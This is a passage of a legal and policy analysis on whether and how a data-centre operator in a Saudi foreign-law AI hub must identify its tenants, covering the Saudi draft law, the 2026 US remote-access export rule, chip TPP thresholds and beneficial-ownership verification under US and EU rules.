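Clyde & Co's summary supports a broad reading because it says the provider itself must comply with the designated state's laws. CMS also lists those laws as governing the hub. In Singh's narrower reading, virtual hubs are under Saudi jurisdiction, and the law of the customer's home country applies to how data is handled. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) likewise says the foreign state's law applies to the data, and adds that Saudi authorities keep emergency and oversight rights where national interests are at risk.

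The wording that Pinsent Masons quote supports the narrow reading. It gives the designated state's courts and authorities "exclusive jurisdiction" over customer content, meaning the software, data, images and other material that customers or their end users store, transmit or process through the hub. This clearly includes an AI model that a tenant trains there, but it does not include the provider's copy of a director's passport unless the customer also stored it there. Al Tamimi & Company also describe the foreign authorities' powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement as applying "in respect of the customer content".

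The older Saudi cloud framework supports the same reading, because its scope clause named "Customer Content and Customer Data" separately. A draft that gives foreign courts jurisdiction only over content therefore probably leaves the provider's records about its customers under Saudi law. Clyde & Co's summary may not conflict with this. A provider has to change its own conduct to comply with foreign rules on content, so the firm may have meant only that the provider must follow those rules when it handles the content.

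On the narrow reading, Saudi Arabia could set one identification rule for all tenants and inspect the provider's files. But if current Saudi regulations contain no such rule, the provider would have no duty to identify tenants until the authorities created one, perhaps as a condition of approval. The customer's records would also come under two legal systems. If the Singapore company rented its chips in a virtual hub, a Singapore court could order the provider to disclose the company's AI models, but the court would have to use Saudi legal procedures to obtain the provider's notes on who owns the company.

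The broad reading would make the duty vary from tenant to tenant. A provider might have to record the ownership of an Indian company, but would have no comparable duty under EU law for a German company renting the next rack of machines. The provider would also have to establish where a customer was domiciled or incorporated before it knew whether it had a duty to make inquiries. These may be different states, as when a company incorporated in Singapore is run from China. Saudi Arabia could limit the complications by approving only a few foreign states. But tenants could still choose where to incorporate, and a provider that wanted one procedure for everyone would have to adopt the strictest.

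Bahrain's 2018 decree on cloud services for foreign parties is the closest enacted law to the virtual hub. Al Tamimi & Company explain that Bahrain's Council of Ministers must issue resolutions designating the data centres the decree covers and the foreign states whose courts may rule on foreign consumers' data. The council had issued none when the firm wrote, so the decree was not yet fully effective.

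Under the Estonia–Luxembourg agreement, Luxembourg promises to keep its officials out of a particular room, whatever is stored there. The Bahraini decree would instead give foreign courts authority over particular customers' data, which does not in itself prevent Bahrain's regulator from inspecting the provider's customer files. The Bahraini model is therefore better suited to a host that wants to screen tenants. A host that copied it would still have to write a duty to verify customers, because giving courts authority over customers' data does not create one.

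### What Saudi Arabia could do about an unidentified tenant

Without a duty to identify tenants in advance, the authorities would have to rely on powers they could use after something went wrong. According to O'Connell, the designated state's courts and authorities could order the provider in a virtual hub to produce, disclose or preserve customer content. Saudi authorities would help enforce such orders once they were final and executable, though EnterpriseAM notes that they would do so only within the bounds of Saudi law.

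These orders could help an investigator who had traced an attack to the hub obtain the attacker's files, but they would be less useful for identifying the attacker. A provider cannot disclose the name of an owner it never asked about, and a false name on an account may lead investigators to the wrong state's courts. The attacker may also have deleted the files and left before any order became final. A preservation order could prevent the deletion if it arrived in time.

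Saudi Arabia could also act on its own initiative. Pinsent Masons report that its authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state. This power is broad, but the authorities would need grounds for that belief, and the published accounts do not describe a regular supply of information about tenants. O'Connell writes that the competent authority's register would list hubs, foreign states and agreements, but does not mention tenants. Singh writes that providers in virtual hubs would have to keep detailed records and be ready for audits, but does not say whether the records would identify customers.

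Saudi Arabia's most drastic power is to end any agreement or cancel any approval. The Council of Ministers, or a body acting for it, could do this to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. Cancelling a hub's approval would be a clumsy response to one suspicious tenant, because it would force out all the others as well. It might also damage Saudi Arabia's reputation with the investors the draft is meant to attract.

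Termination would also be slow. In a virtual hub, the law's provisions would continue to apply for 120 days so that customers could move their data. Pinsent Masons write that the termination notice could extend this period, whereas Reed Smith describe 120 days as the maximum. A tenant could therefore keep training an AI model for about four more months, unless someone used another power to stop it sooner. In private and extended hubs, the bilateral agreement would set the period.

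The threat of termination may be more useful than termination itself. An operator that has filled a hall with expensive chips has good reason to keep the Saudi government satisfied, and would probably provide a list of tenants if asked informally, even if the law did not require it. In the example zone, however, the list might name only the Singapore company, because neither EU law nor, apparently, existing Saudi cloud regulation would have required the operator to ask about the company's Chinese majority owner.

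## Screening duties that come with US chips

Even if no customer-identification law applied to it, the operator in the example zone would have to ask who owns its tenant, because the machines it rents out are subject to US export controls. These controls cover Nvidia's H100 wherever it is and whoever owns it. Since 19 November 2026, they have depended partly on which customers a data centre serves remotely.

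The United States bases this claim on its control of the chips, so the claim applies wherever the operator is incorporated and whichever state's law governs the data centre. The 2024 proposal leaves out a Saudi company that owns its machines, but the export rules cover that company as soon as it installs Nvidia's best chips.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly control goods, software and technology, not services. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item out of the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change its user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The regulations also cover many foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

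A cloud customer sends data to a machine and gets results back, but receives no goods. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was outside the regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a foreign user who ran software remotely on US servers had received no export, provided the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

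Under these opinions, once the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could still rent thousands of them in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies under restrictions. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. On the bureau's older view, renting out the chips would not in itself have been an export.

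Guidance that the bureau issued on 31 May 2026 did not settle the matter. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain that it confirmed a requirement dating from November 2023. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company itself is elsewhere. (Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.)

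That requirement would stop the tenant in the example from buying H100s for its own premises in Singapore without a licence. But chips that a Saudi operator buys are destined for the operator, and a tenant that only rents them arguably receives nothing. The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice, but it did not define the term.

### What the 2026 remote-access rule requires

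The rule of November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre may be in any country, and it may provide "direct or indirect" access "to or for" that company. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

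(The rule calls the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors. An executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the phrase does not mean AI that surpasses people.)

In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The bureau can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. The words "direct or indirect" seem to cover computing power that reaches a Chinese company through a reseller. "To or for" may also cover a contractor from another country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, although the preamble does not discuss that case.

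A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to one data centre or several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

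The bureau still controls the movement and use of the chip, and Wiley write that the rule narrows the older position but does not entirely overturn it. A data centre whose chips fall outside US controls therefore has no duty under the rule, however many Chinese customers it has. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm of that name, is not quite right to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

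The rule can still apply to chips that have already reached their destination. If a data centre later starts providing a significant volume of computing power to companies covered by the rule, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. That company also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made goods containing only a small share of controlled US parts.

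Data centres that were already providing such services when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". With this phrase the bureau threatens their supply of new chips but does not say that the continued service is itself a violation, perhaps because a service that continues unchanged is hard to describe as an export, a reexport or a transfer. The threat is still serious, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

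An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. An operator that relied on the exception would have to find out what its tenant was doing with the chips, which it usually cannot observe. It could ask for a written description of the work and check whether the tenant's business needed that many chips. These checks would not detect a tenant that ran a recommender system for a few months and then used the same machines to train a language model.

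The rule is an interim final rule, so it is in force while the bureau takes comments. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, and the thresholds and exceptions could change after that.

### How the exporter's duty becomes the operator's

A company that sells servers to a data centre near Riyadh will probably never deal with the tenants. It has to ask the operator whom the machines will serve to show that it did not ignore obvious warning signs. It may also want a written assurance that the operator will not exceed the threshold, and a promise to report changes. The operator can honestly give that assurance only if it knows where its tenants and their parent companies are headquartered. Exporters can therefore use contracts to impose a KYC check on a company that no US customer-identification rule covers.

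The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers" and to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. They must therefore look even for ownership that would not trigger the licence requirement. For example, a Singapore company with a Singaporean majority owner and a 20 percent Chinese shareholder would ordinarily have no Chinese parent, so it would not trigger the requirement, but the operator has to learn about the 20 percent stake before it can conclude this.

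The 2024 proposal focuses on individual beneficial owners, whereas the export rule depends on the company at the top of the ownership chain. In the example, the individual's 24 percent stake is just below the proposal's threshold. Under the export rule, the relevant owner is the Chinese company with 60 percent, which the operator would find by asking a single question about shareholders.

Because the check focuses on companies, it is also easier to reconcile with the GDPR in the example zone. An operator can record that a tenant's parent company is headquartered in Shanghai without handling anyone's personal data.

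### The example tenant and the threshold

The example tenant has a Chinese parent, so the number of chips decides whether it triggers the licence requirement.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation must use the chip's speed on ordinary, "dense" data. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed, which the chip reaches only on data with many zeros that it can skip.

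The most common version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The tenant's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, almost a third above the threshold. If the tenant rented 757 chips, the total would be 11,984,824 and the operator would not need a licence for that tenant. One more chip would raise the total to 12,000,656, which is above the threshold.

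Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. The table uses Nvidia's dense ratings for the H100 and two later chips, the B200 and the version of Blackwell Ultra in its GB300 servers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | TPP of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 757 | 15.8 million |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 333 | 36 million |
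| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 | 60 million |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. Two racks have a total processing performance of 8.64 million and three have 12.96 million, so a third rack is enough to require a licence.

TPP measures speed, not the total computing a tenant does. An H100 performs 16-bit operations, which are common in AI training, at about half its 8-bit rate. A tenant that ran 757 H100s for a year at 40 percent of that 16-bit speed would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly thirty times what OpenAI needed for GPT-3. A tenant that rented 800 for one afternoon would perform far fewer but still exceed the threshold, unless the bureau read "volume" as involving time. The limit is therefore better at keeping Chinese companies from training the largest models quickly than at keeping them from training models at all.

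An exception in the now-withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gives a rough sense of how strict the new threshold is. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it let exporters send each recipient chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception limited shipments of chips, not access to them, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the new threshold is low enough to affect orders that a large cloud company would consider routine.

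Timing determines who must apply for the licence. If the operator is already negotiating with the example tenant when it orders the chips, the exporter probably has to apply, because it knows or should find out what the chips are for. If the tenant arrives after the chips are running, the operator would ordinarily have to apply before it starts the service. The operator could also have to apply if the tenant had independent owners when it signed the contract and the Chinese company bought its 60 percent six months later. The operator should therefore check ownership at the start of the contract and require the tenant to report any later changes. The 90-day period would not help the zone in any of these cases, since the zone has not yet opened.

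It is unclear whether the bureau would count several tenants together. The preamble refers to access for "an entity" when it describes the new § 744.24, but to "companies" when it summarises the rule and discusses later changes of use. Morrison Foerster refers to total computing power for "companies" and lists how to aggregate it among the points on which the industry should consider commenting.

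Suppose two unrelated tenants with Chinese parents each rented 400 H100s in the example zone. Each would have a TPP of 6,332,800, well within the threshold, but their combined 12,665,600 would exceed it. The word "aggregate" and the rule's focus on what a data centre provides both favour counting them together. So does the rule's purpose, since a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing its order among subsidiaries. The main argument against counting them together is the singular "an entity", but legal drafters often use the singular to cover the plural.

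The answer affects how many tenants the operator must check. If each tenant counts separately, the operator can concentrate on orders of more than 757 H100s. If tenants count together, even a Chinese-owned tenant with only eight chips uses up part of a shared allowance, so the operator must know the ultimate parent of every tenant that rents the chips. A cautious operator will assume they count together until the bureau decides.

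If the US parent's network lets customers move work freely between data centres in Riyadh, Frankfurt and Singapore, Chinese-owned customers at all three sites may share one allowance. The Saudi draft would require a hub to be physically isolated, but physical isolation does not prevent a digital link. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the machines that serve customers with a Chinese parent from those that serve everyone else. To do that, an operator must first identify these customers.

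### Conditions on chips sent to Saudi Arabia

The chips in the example zone would need a licence even without the Chinese-owned tenant. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 (which includes Saudi Arabia) and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the bureau saw a higher risk there that chips would be diverted.

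For those five countries, but not for Saudi Arabia, companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A US cloud company could therefore send chips to its subsidiary in Singapore without this licence, but not to its subsidiary in Riyadh. The bureau can use the licence to set conditions on customer screening before the zone has any tenants.

In November 2025 Commerce authorised HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The approvals are subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase that also appears in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The phrase does not specify what either company must ask its customers. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each authorisation covers 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the new threshold. If HUMAIN installed all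 its chips in linked data centres, it could rent only 200 of them (less than 1 percent) to companies covered by the rule before it needed a further licence.

US policy on chips for China gives an example of a detailed screening condition. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau, and began to review applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this change to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The preamble requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

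An applicant must get a description of these procedures from the recipient and give it to the bureau. It must also provide a list of any intended remote IaaS users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. The recipient may not give remote access to military users or to other parties that the export rules bar.

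A recipient that rents out the chips must meet further conditions. It may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model elsewhere.) The recipient also may not let a barred party use such a model, even indirectly. These conditions address the risk that a lawful tenant will pass on what it has made, which checks at the start of a contract cannot prevent.

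A Saudi licence on this model would require the operator in the example zone to put its screening procedure in writing and to report the Singapore tenant to the US government as a company with a Chinese parent. But the January policy does not define a "rigorous" procedure or specify which documents a recipient must collect, how often it must recheck them or what it should do when a customer refuses to answer. Those details would depend on the individual licence, so operators in the same zone could have different duties, and the public may never see the licences.

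How the bureau treats an application also depends heavily on whether the tenant buys or rents the chips. Under the text of the January policy, if the example tenant tried to buy H100s for Singapore, the bureau would presume that it should refuse the licence, because the tenant has a Chinese parent and is outside China. If the tenant rented the same number in Riyadh, the bureau would consider the application case by case under the November rule.

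### The government's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that access to large amounts of computing power can help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The danger is the same whether the chips are in the user's country or abroad. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years.

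Lawyers have been more critical of what the bureau wrote about earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers. Morrison Foerster describes its assertions about their legal status as "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a good argument that it did nothing wrong, and the May guidance, which let operators continue, supports that argument. It may still prefer to apply for a licence, because it needs the bureau's approval for its next shipment.

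The early commercial effect seems large. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule took effect. The estimate covers only about two weeks, and some of the delayed contracts may go ahead under a licence, so it is better evidence that the rule changed companies' behaviour than of how much they will lose.

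SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese AI companies may move training back to China and use foreign data centres to run finished models. The rule would limit that use too, because the bureau wants to restrict computing power for both training and running advanced models. The firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. If that is correct, tenant screening does not cover a large source of computing power.

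The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bureau could then control chip rentals directly, without having to show that anyone had exported or transferred a chip. This would strengthen its position against data centres that installed their chips years ago.

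Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) lists two Republican and two Democratic senators who backed the Senate version. As far as the published record shows, the bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Wise advises cloud companies to expect more customer verification and more detailed records of individual transactions. The November rule already requires some of this.

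The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected that the bill would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. This concern is reasonable for a broad power over all foreign cloud customers, but it applies less to the November rule, which affects large volumes of computing power for companies tied to a short list of countries. US providers may still lose revenue that would have paid for research.

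### Whether foreign law changes a chip's destination

An operator in the example zone might argue that its chips went to the European Union, because an EU member's law applies to them. Chip exports to most EU members don't require a licence based on country group, so this argument could spare the operator from applying for one.

The argument would probably fail because the regulations define exports and reexports by where an item physically goes, and the chips would go to Saudi Arabia. Legal status does matter in some cases. For example, transferring a spacecraft's registration, control or ownership to a foreigner can count as an export even if the spacecraft does not move. The bureau could write a similar provision for data centres under foreign law, but the November preamble does not propose one.

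Success would not help much with the example tenant, because the remote-access rule covers data centres "wherever located". 1,000 H100s for a company with a Chinese parent would require a licence in either Riyadh or Frankfurt, whichever state's law applied.

The rule has a weakness in the opposite case, where China is the guest state of an extended hub and a French company rents chips there. Neither the tenant nor its parent would have its headquarters in China, so the rule's test would not be met. Yet a Chinese court might be able to order the disclosure of the French company's model. The bureau could address this when considering the licence to send the chips to Saudi Arabia, and would very likely refuse the licence. But if China became the guest state after the chips had arrived, the change of law would not obviously count as a change of user or use. A licence for a foreign-law zone should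 therefore name the guest state and require a new application if another state replaces it.

An agreement to apply foreign law in the zone could also make the US conditions hard to enforce. US officials normally need the host government's consent to inspect exported goods abroad. If the Saudi agreement gave the hall immunity, they might also need the guest state's consent. Saudi restrictions on disclosing subscriber data could prevent the operator from sending the US government a list of its tenants, although the operator could probably avoid this by having tenants consent to disclosure in their contracts.

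Saudi Arabia would have its own reasons to make such checks possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. Saudi Arabia could face these penalties over a tenant's evasion in a data hall that the state had promised not to enter.

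## Identifying and verifying a tenant, step by step

US export controls give the operator in the example zone good reason to find out who owns its tenant, but they set out no procedure for doing so. The most detailed published procedure is in the 2024 proposed rule, which has not been adopted and would not bind this operator because the operator is a Saudi subsidiary. The rule would, however, bind a branch of the same US company in the same hall, and Saudi Arabia or the guest state could copy it. Suppose, then, that the US company runs the hall as a branch, that the law of an EU member applies there, and that Commerce has adopted the rule unchanged.

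### What the branch would have to collect

The branch would first find out whether the tenant and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account, according to the text in AGORA. The branch would have to make reasonable efforts to check a tenant's claim to be a US person. In the example, this step is short because the tenant is a Singapore company.

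Before opening the account, the branch would need:

- the tenant's name, and any other names it trades under
- its principal place of business and its country of incorporation
- the places from which it will use the chips
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the source of payment, such as a card number, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses (internet connection numbers) from which anyone uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access

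In a zone, it helps to ask where the service will be used. If the Singapore company's engineers worked in Shanghai, it would have to tell the branch. The branch can check the answer against the IP addresses, though not very well, because a virtual private network can hide where a user is, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

Some of the list is hard to apply literally. Nobody can use an account before it opens, so the branch would presumably record most IP addresses as they appeared. The list also covers foreign beneficial owners, which would mean asking for a shareholder's payment details even if that shareholder had never paid for the service.

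The list does not include the tenant's parent company. A company has to name its beneficial owners, but only individuals can be beneficial owners, so the branch could comply with the rule without recording the Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the tenant. The branch would probably find that company while looking for the individuals behind it, and it should record the name because the 2026 remote-access rule depends on the ultimate parent.

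The Department of Commerce believed that many providers already collected this information, although commenters had told it that practice varied. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while people are using it, finds that large cloud companies can identify each customer account and trace its requests, but distinguishes this from full regulatory KYC. Such logs would supply the IP addresses but not the identity of the tenant's owner.

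EU privacy law complicates the collection of this information. Commerce addressed the problem in one sentence, writing that the information was either unprotected or fell within "relevant exemptions", which it did not name. The GDPR does not protect companies, so a corporate tenant's name and registered address are unprotected, but it does cover an individual's home address and, in most cases, IP address.

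*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with privacy rules. On the separate worry that checks would amount to surveillance, a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that they would not show the government what customers store or compute. That is correct, but an operator in the example zone would have trouble with the identity data itself. It probably has a lawful reason to collect the data, though sending it abroad is harder.

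### Whether the individual with 24 percent counts

The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a customer or "owns or controls at least 25 percent" of its ownership interests. In the example, an individual owns 40 percent of the Chinese company that owns 60 percent of the tenant. The definition does not specify how to count this indirect stake.

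Commerce is very unlikely to have intended the ownership test to count only shares that an individual holds directly, because any owner could then avoid the test by setting up a holding company. On that narrowest reading, nothing would count for this individual, who holds no shares directly.

The wording closely follows a definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, which used the same two tests in its 2021 proposal for a register of company owners. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) quotes FinCEN's final version, which covers individuals who meet either test "directly or indirectly". Commerce left those words out and did not explain why.

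If Commerce followed FinCEN's practice, the branch would trace ownership through the Chinese company to the people above it, multiplying the percentage stakes at each level, as Akin Gump's *New Guidance on the Subsidiary Exemption* describes. SnapBOI's *How does a reporting company report a corporate trustee* gives an example in which an individual owns 60 percent of the company that acts as trustee, and the trust holds 50 percent of another company. The individual therefore counts as owning or controlling 30 percent of that other company. By the same method, the individual in the example zone would have 24 percent.

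The individual's 24 percent stake in the tenant is one percentage point below the threshold. It would reach 25 percent if the Chinese company owned 62.5 percent of the tenant, or if the individual also held 1 percent of the tenant directly. An owner who knows the threshold can stay below it by selling a few shares.

The branch would therefore have to ask who controls the tenant. Commerce did not define "substantial control" and invited comments on its meaning. Under FinCEN's register rules, those with substantial control include senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove them or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. By that definition, the tenant's chief executive would always be a beneficial owner, so the branch would have at least one name on file, though perhaps not the most important one.

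Whether the 40 percent shareholder has control depends on who owns the rest of the Chinese company. If thousands of small investors do, the 40 percent shareholder can probably choose the Chinese company's board and, through that board, the tenant's. If one person owns the remaining 60 percent, that person indirectly owns 36 percent of the tenant and is clearly a beneficial owner, while the 40 percent shareholder may have little influence.

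The words "or controls" in the ownership test lead to the same inquiry. Someone who controls the Chinese company arguably controls its entire 60 percent stake in the tenant, regardless of the result of multiplying the ownership percentages. The branch would have to ask for the Chinese company's shareholder list and any voting agreements. The rule does not specify how far the branch must pursue this information if the tenant refuses.

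EU anti-money-laundering law handles this case better. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027, also generally multiplies indirect stakes, but it treats ownership of more than half of a company as control. If one company controls another, anyone with at least 25 percent of the controlling company is a beneficial owner of both. The individual in the example has 40 percent of a company that controls the tenant, so they are a beneficial owner of the tenant.

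| Way of counting | The individual's position | Beneficial owner of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shares only | 0 percent | Only through control |
| Multiplied stakes, as under FinCEN's rules | 0.40 × 0.60 = 24 percent | Only through control |
| EU rule for layered ownership | 40 percent of a company that controls the tenant | Yes |

The EU regulation does not cover cloud providers, so an operator renting 1,000 AI chips to the tenant might not have to identify this individual, although a bank in the guest state would have to do so before opening an account for the tenant. If the guest state or Saudi Arabia wrote its own rule for zones, it could copy the EU test, which would spare operators most disputes about who controls a tenant.

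### Verifying the answers

After collecting the information, the branch would have to verify the identity of the tenant and its foreign beneficial owners. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. The rule does not list acceptable documents. For the example tenant, a sensible branch would ask for a certificate of incorporation and the beneficial owners' passports. It could then obtain an extract from Singapore's company register itself and check that the first payment came from an account in the tenant's name.

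If these methods failed or raised doubts, the branch would have to learn more about the individuals behind the account, including whoever signed for it. Commerce had not decided whether to require particular methods, such as verifying a payment, or whether a reference to the US government's technical guidelines on digital identity would help, and it asked about both in the proposal.

A passport shows that a person exists, but not that the person owns the tenant. The rule's verification steps concern the identities of the beneficial owners and do not separately test whether the tenant has named the right ones. A tenant could name a cooperative employee as its owner and supply that employee's genuine passport. Register extracts give better protection because they list shareholders, but the Singapore extract would lead only to the Chinese company, and the branch would then need Chinese records.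 In countries that keep ownership secret, the branch might have only the tenant's own papers.

Egan and Heim expected providers to check answers against government registers. One of these, FinCEN's, has since become much less useful because the agency exempted all companies formed in the United States, and their owners, from reporting to it (FinCEN, 2025). Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report. This makes little difference to the Singapore tenant, but it would matter in a virtual hub under US law, where the tenants would be US companies.

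The check clearly fails if the tenant refuses to name its owners or a register lists a different shareholder. In other cases, the branch traces ownership to a company about which it can learn nothing more. The branch would have to decide in advance when to refuse an account, what a tenant may do while the check continues, when to close the account, and how to help an honest customer who fails the check.

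The proposal is inconsistent about whether a tenant may use an account before the identity check is finished. One provision requires procedures for verifying identity before an account opens, but the next lets the provider set terms for using the account during the check, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow early access. Early access to a small web server may be tolerable, although an attacker could do damage with one. With 1,000 AI chips, a tenant could train a model within weeks and download it before the check failed. A careful branch would allow only a handful of chips until it had finished the check.

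### Where the records would be

The branch would have to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of each document, the methods and results of its verification, and an explanation of how it resolved any important discrepancy. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the tenant last used it. Commerce chose this period so that investigators could still obtain the records if they came to suspect an account. A tenant who left an account open but unused for more than two years could return after the branch had deleted the records, and Commerce asked whether the provider should then collect the information again.

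Only employees who need the records may access them, and the branch may not share them with outsiders unless the rule or other law allows it. But the rule does not require the operator to keep the records in any particular country.

In a foreign-law zone, where the records are kept affects who can see them. The hall's immunity from Saudi inspectors might cover records kept there but not those in a Riyadh office. If the branch kept a copy at its US headquarters, American investigators could obtain it through ordinary US procedures. They might not need the copy, though, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over customer records they control abroad.

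The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU, and it could also restrict sending data out of an extended hub governed by an EU member's law. A subsidiary that sent an owner's passport to its US parent would be transferring data to another company and would need a safeguard such as approved contract terms. A branch and its headquarters are the same company, so the transfer rules arguably do not apply between them. In a virtual hub, Saudi law probably governs the provider's own records, so the operator would have to check the kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law instead.

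The 2024 proposed rule would also require the operator to keep its information current. The tenant would have to report new beneficial owners, and the operator would have to recheck the tenant's information periodically, at intervals it chose according to the risk. However, if a Chinese company that had widely held shares and that nobody controlled bought 60 percent of the tenant, no individual would become a beneficial owner. The tenant would then have nothing to report under the proposed rule, even though the purchase could trigger a licence requirement under the export rule.

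### What the operator would send to Washington

Most of the customer file would stay with the operator. Under § 7.304, the operator would send Commerce a certification form describing its CIP and its methods for detecting attacks, stating how many customers it has, and listing its foreign resellers. A new provider would have to file before giving any foreign customer an account, and every provider would have to renew the certification every year.

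The form must include the number of foreign customers whose identity the operator has not verified. For each, the operator would state when it opened the account, how it was trying to complete the check, and when it would cut off access if it could not. It would also report the number of failed verification attempts since the last certification and the outcome of each. An operator could probably supply most of this without naming individuals, and so without much difficulty under the GDPR.

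Commerce could learn little from these figures about how good the checks were, because they include only the failures that the operator noticed. An operator that accepted every passport would report no failures. Commerce could assess the operator's compliance and request an audit. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A violation involving a $10 million contract could therefore cost $20 million. Penalties seem to matter. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

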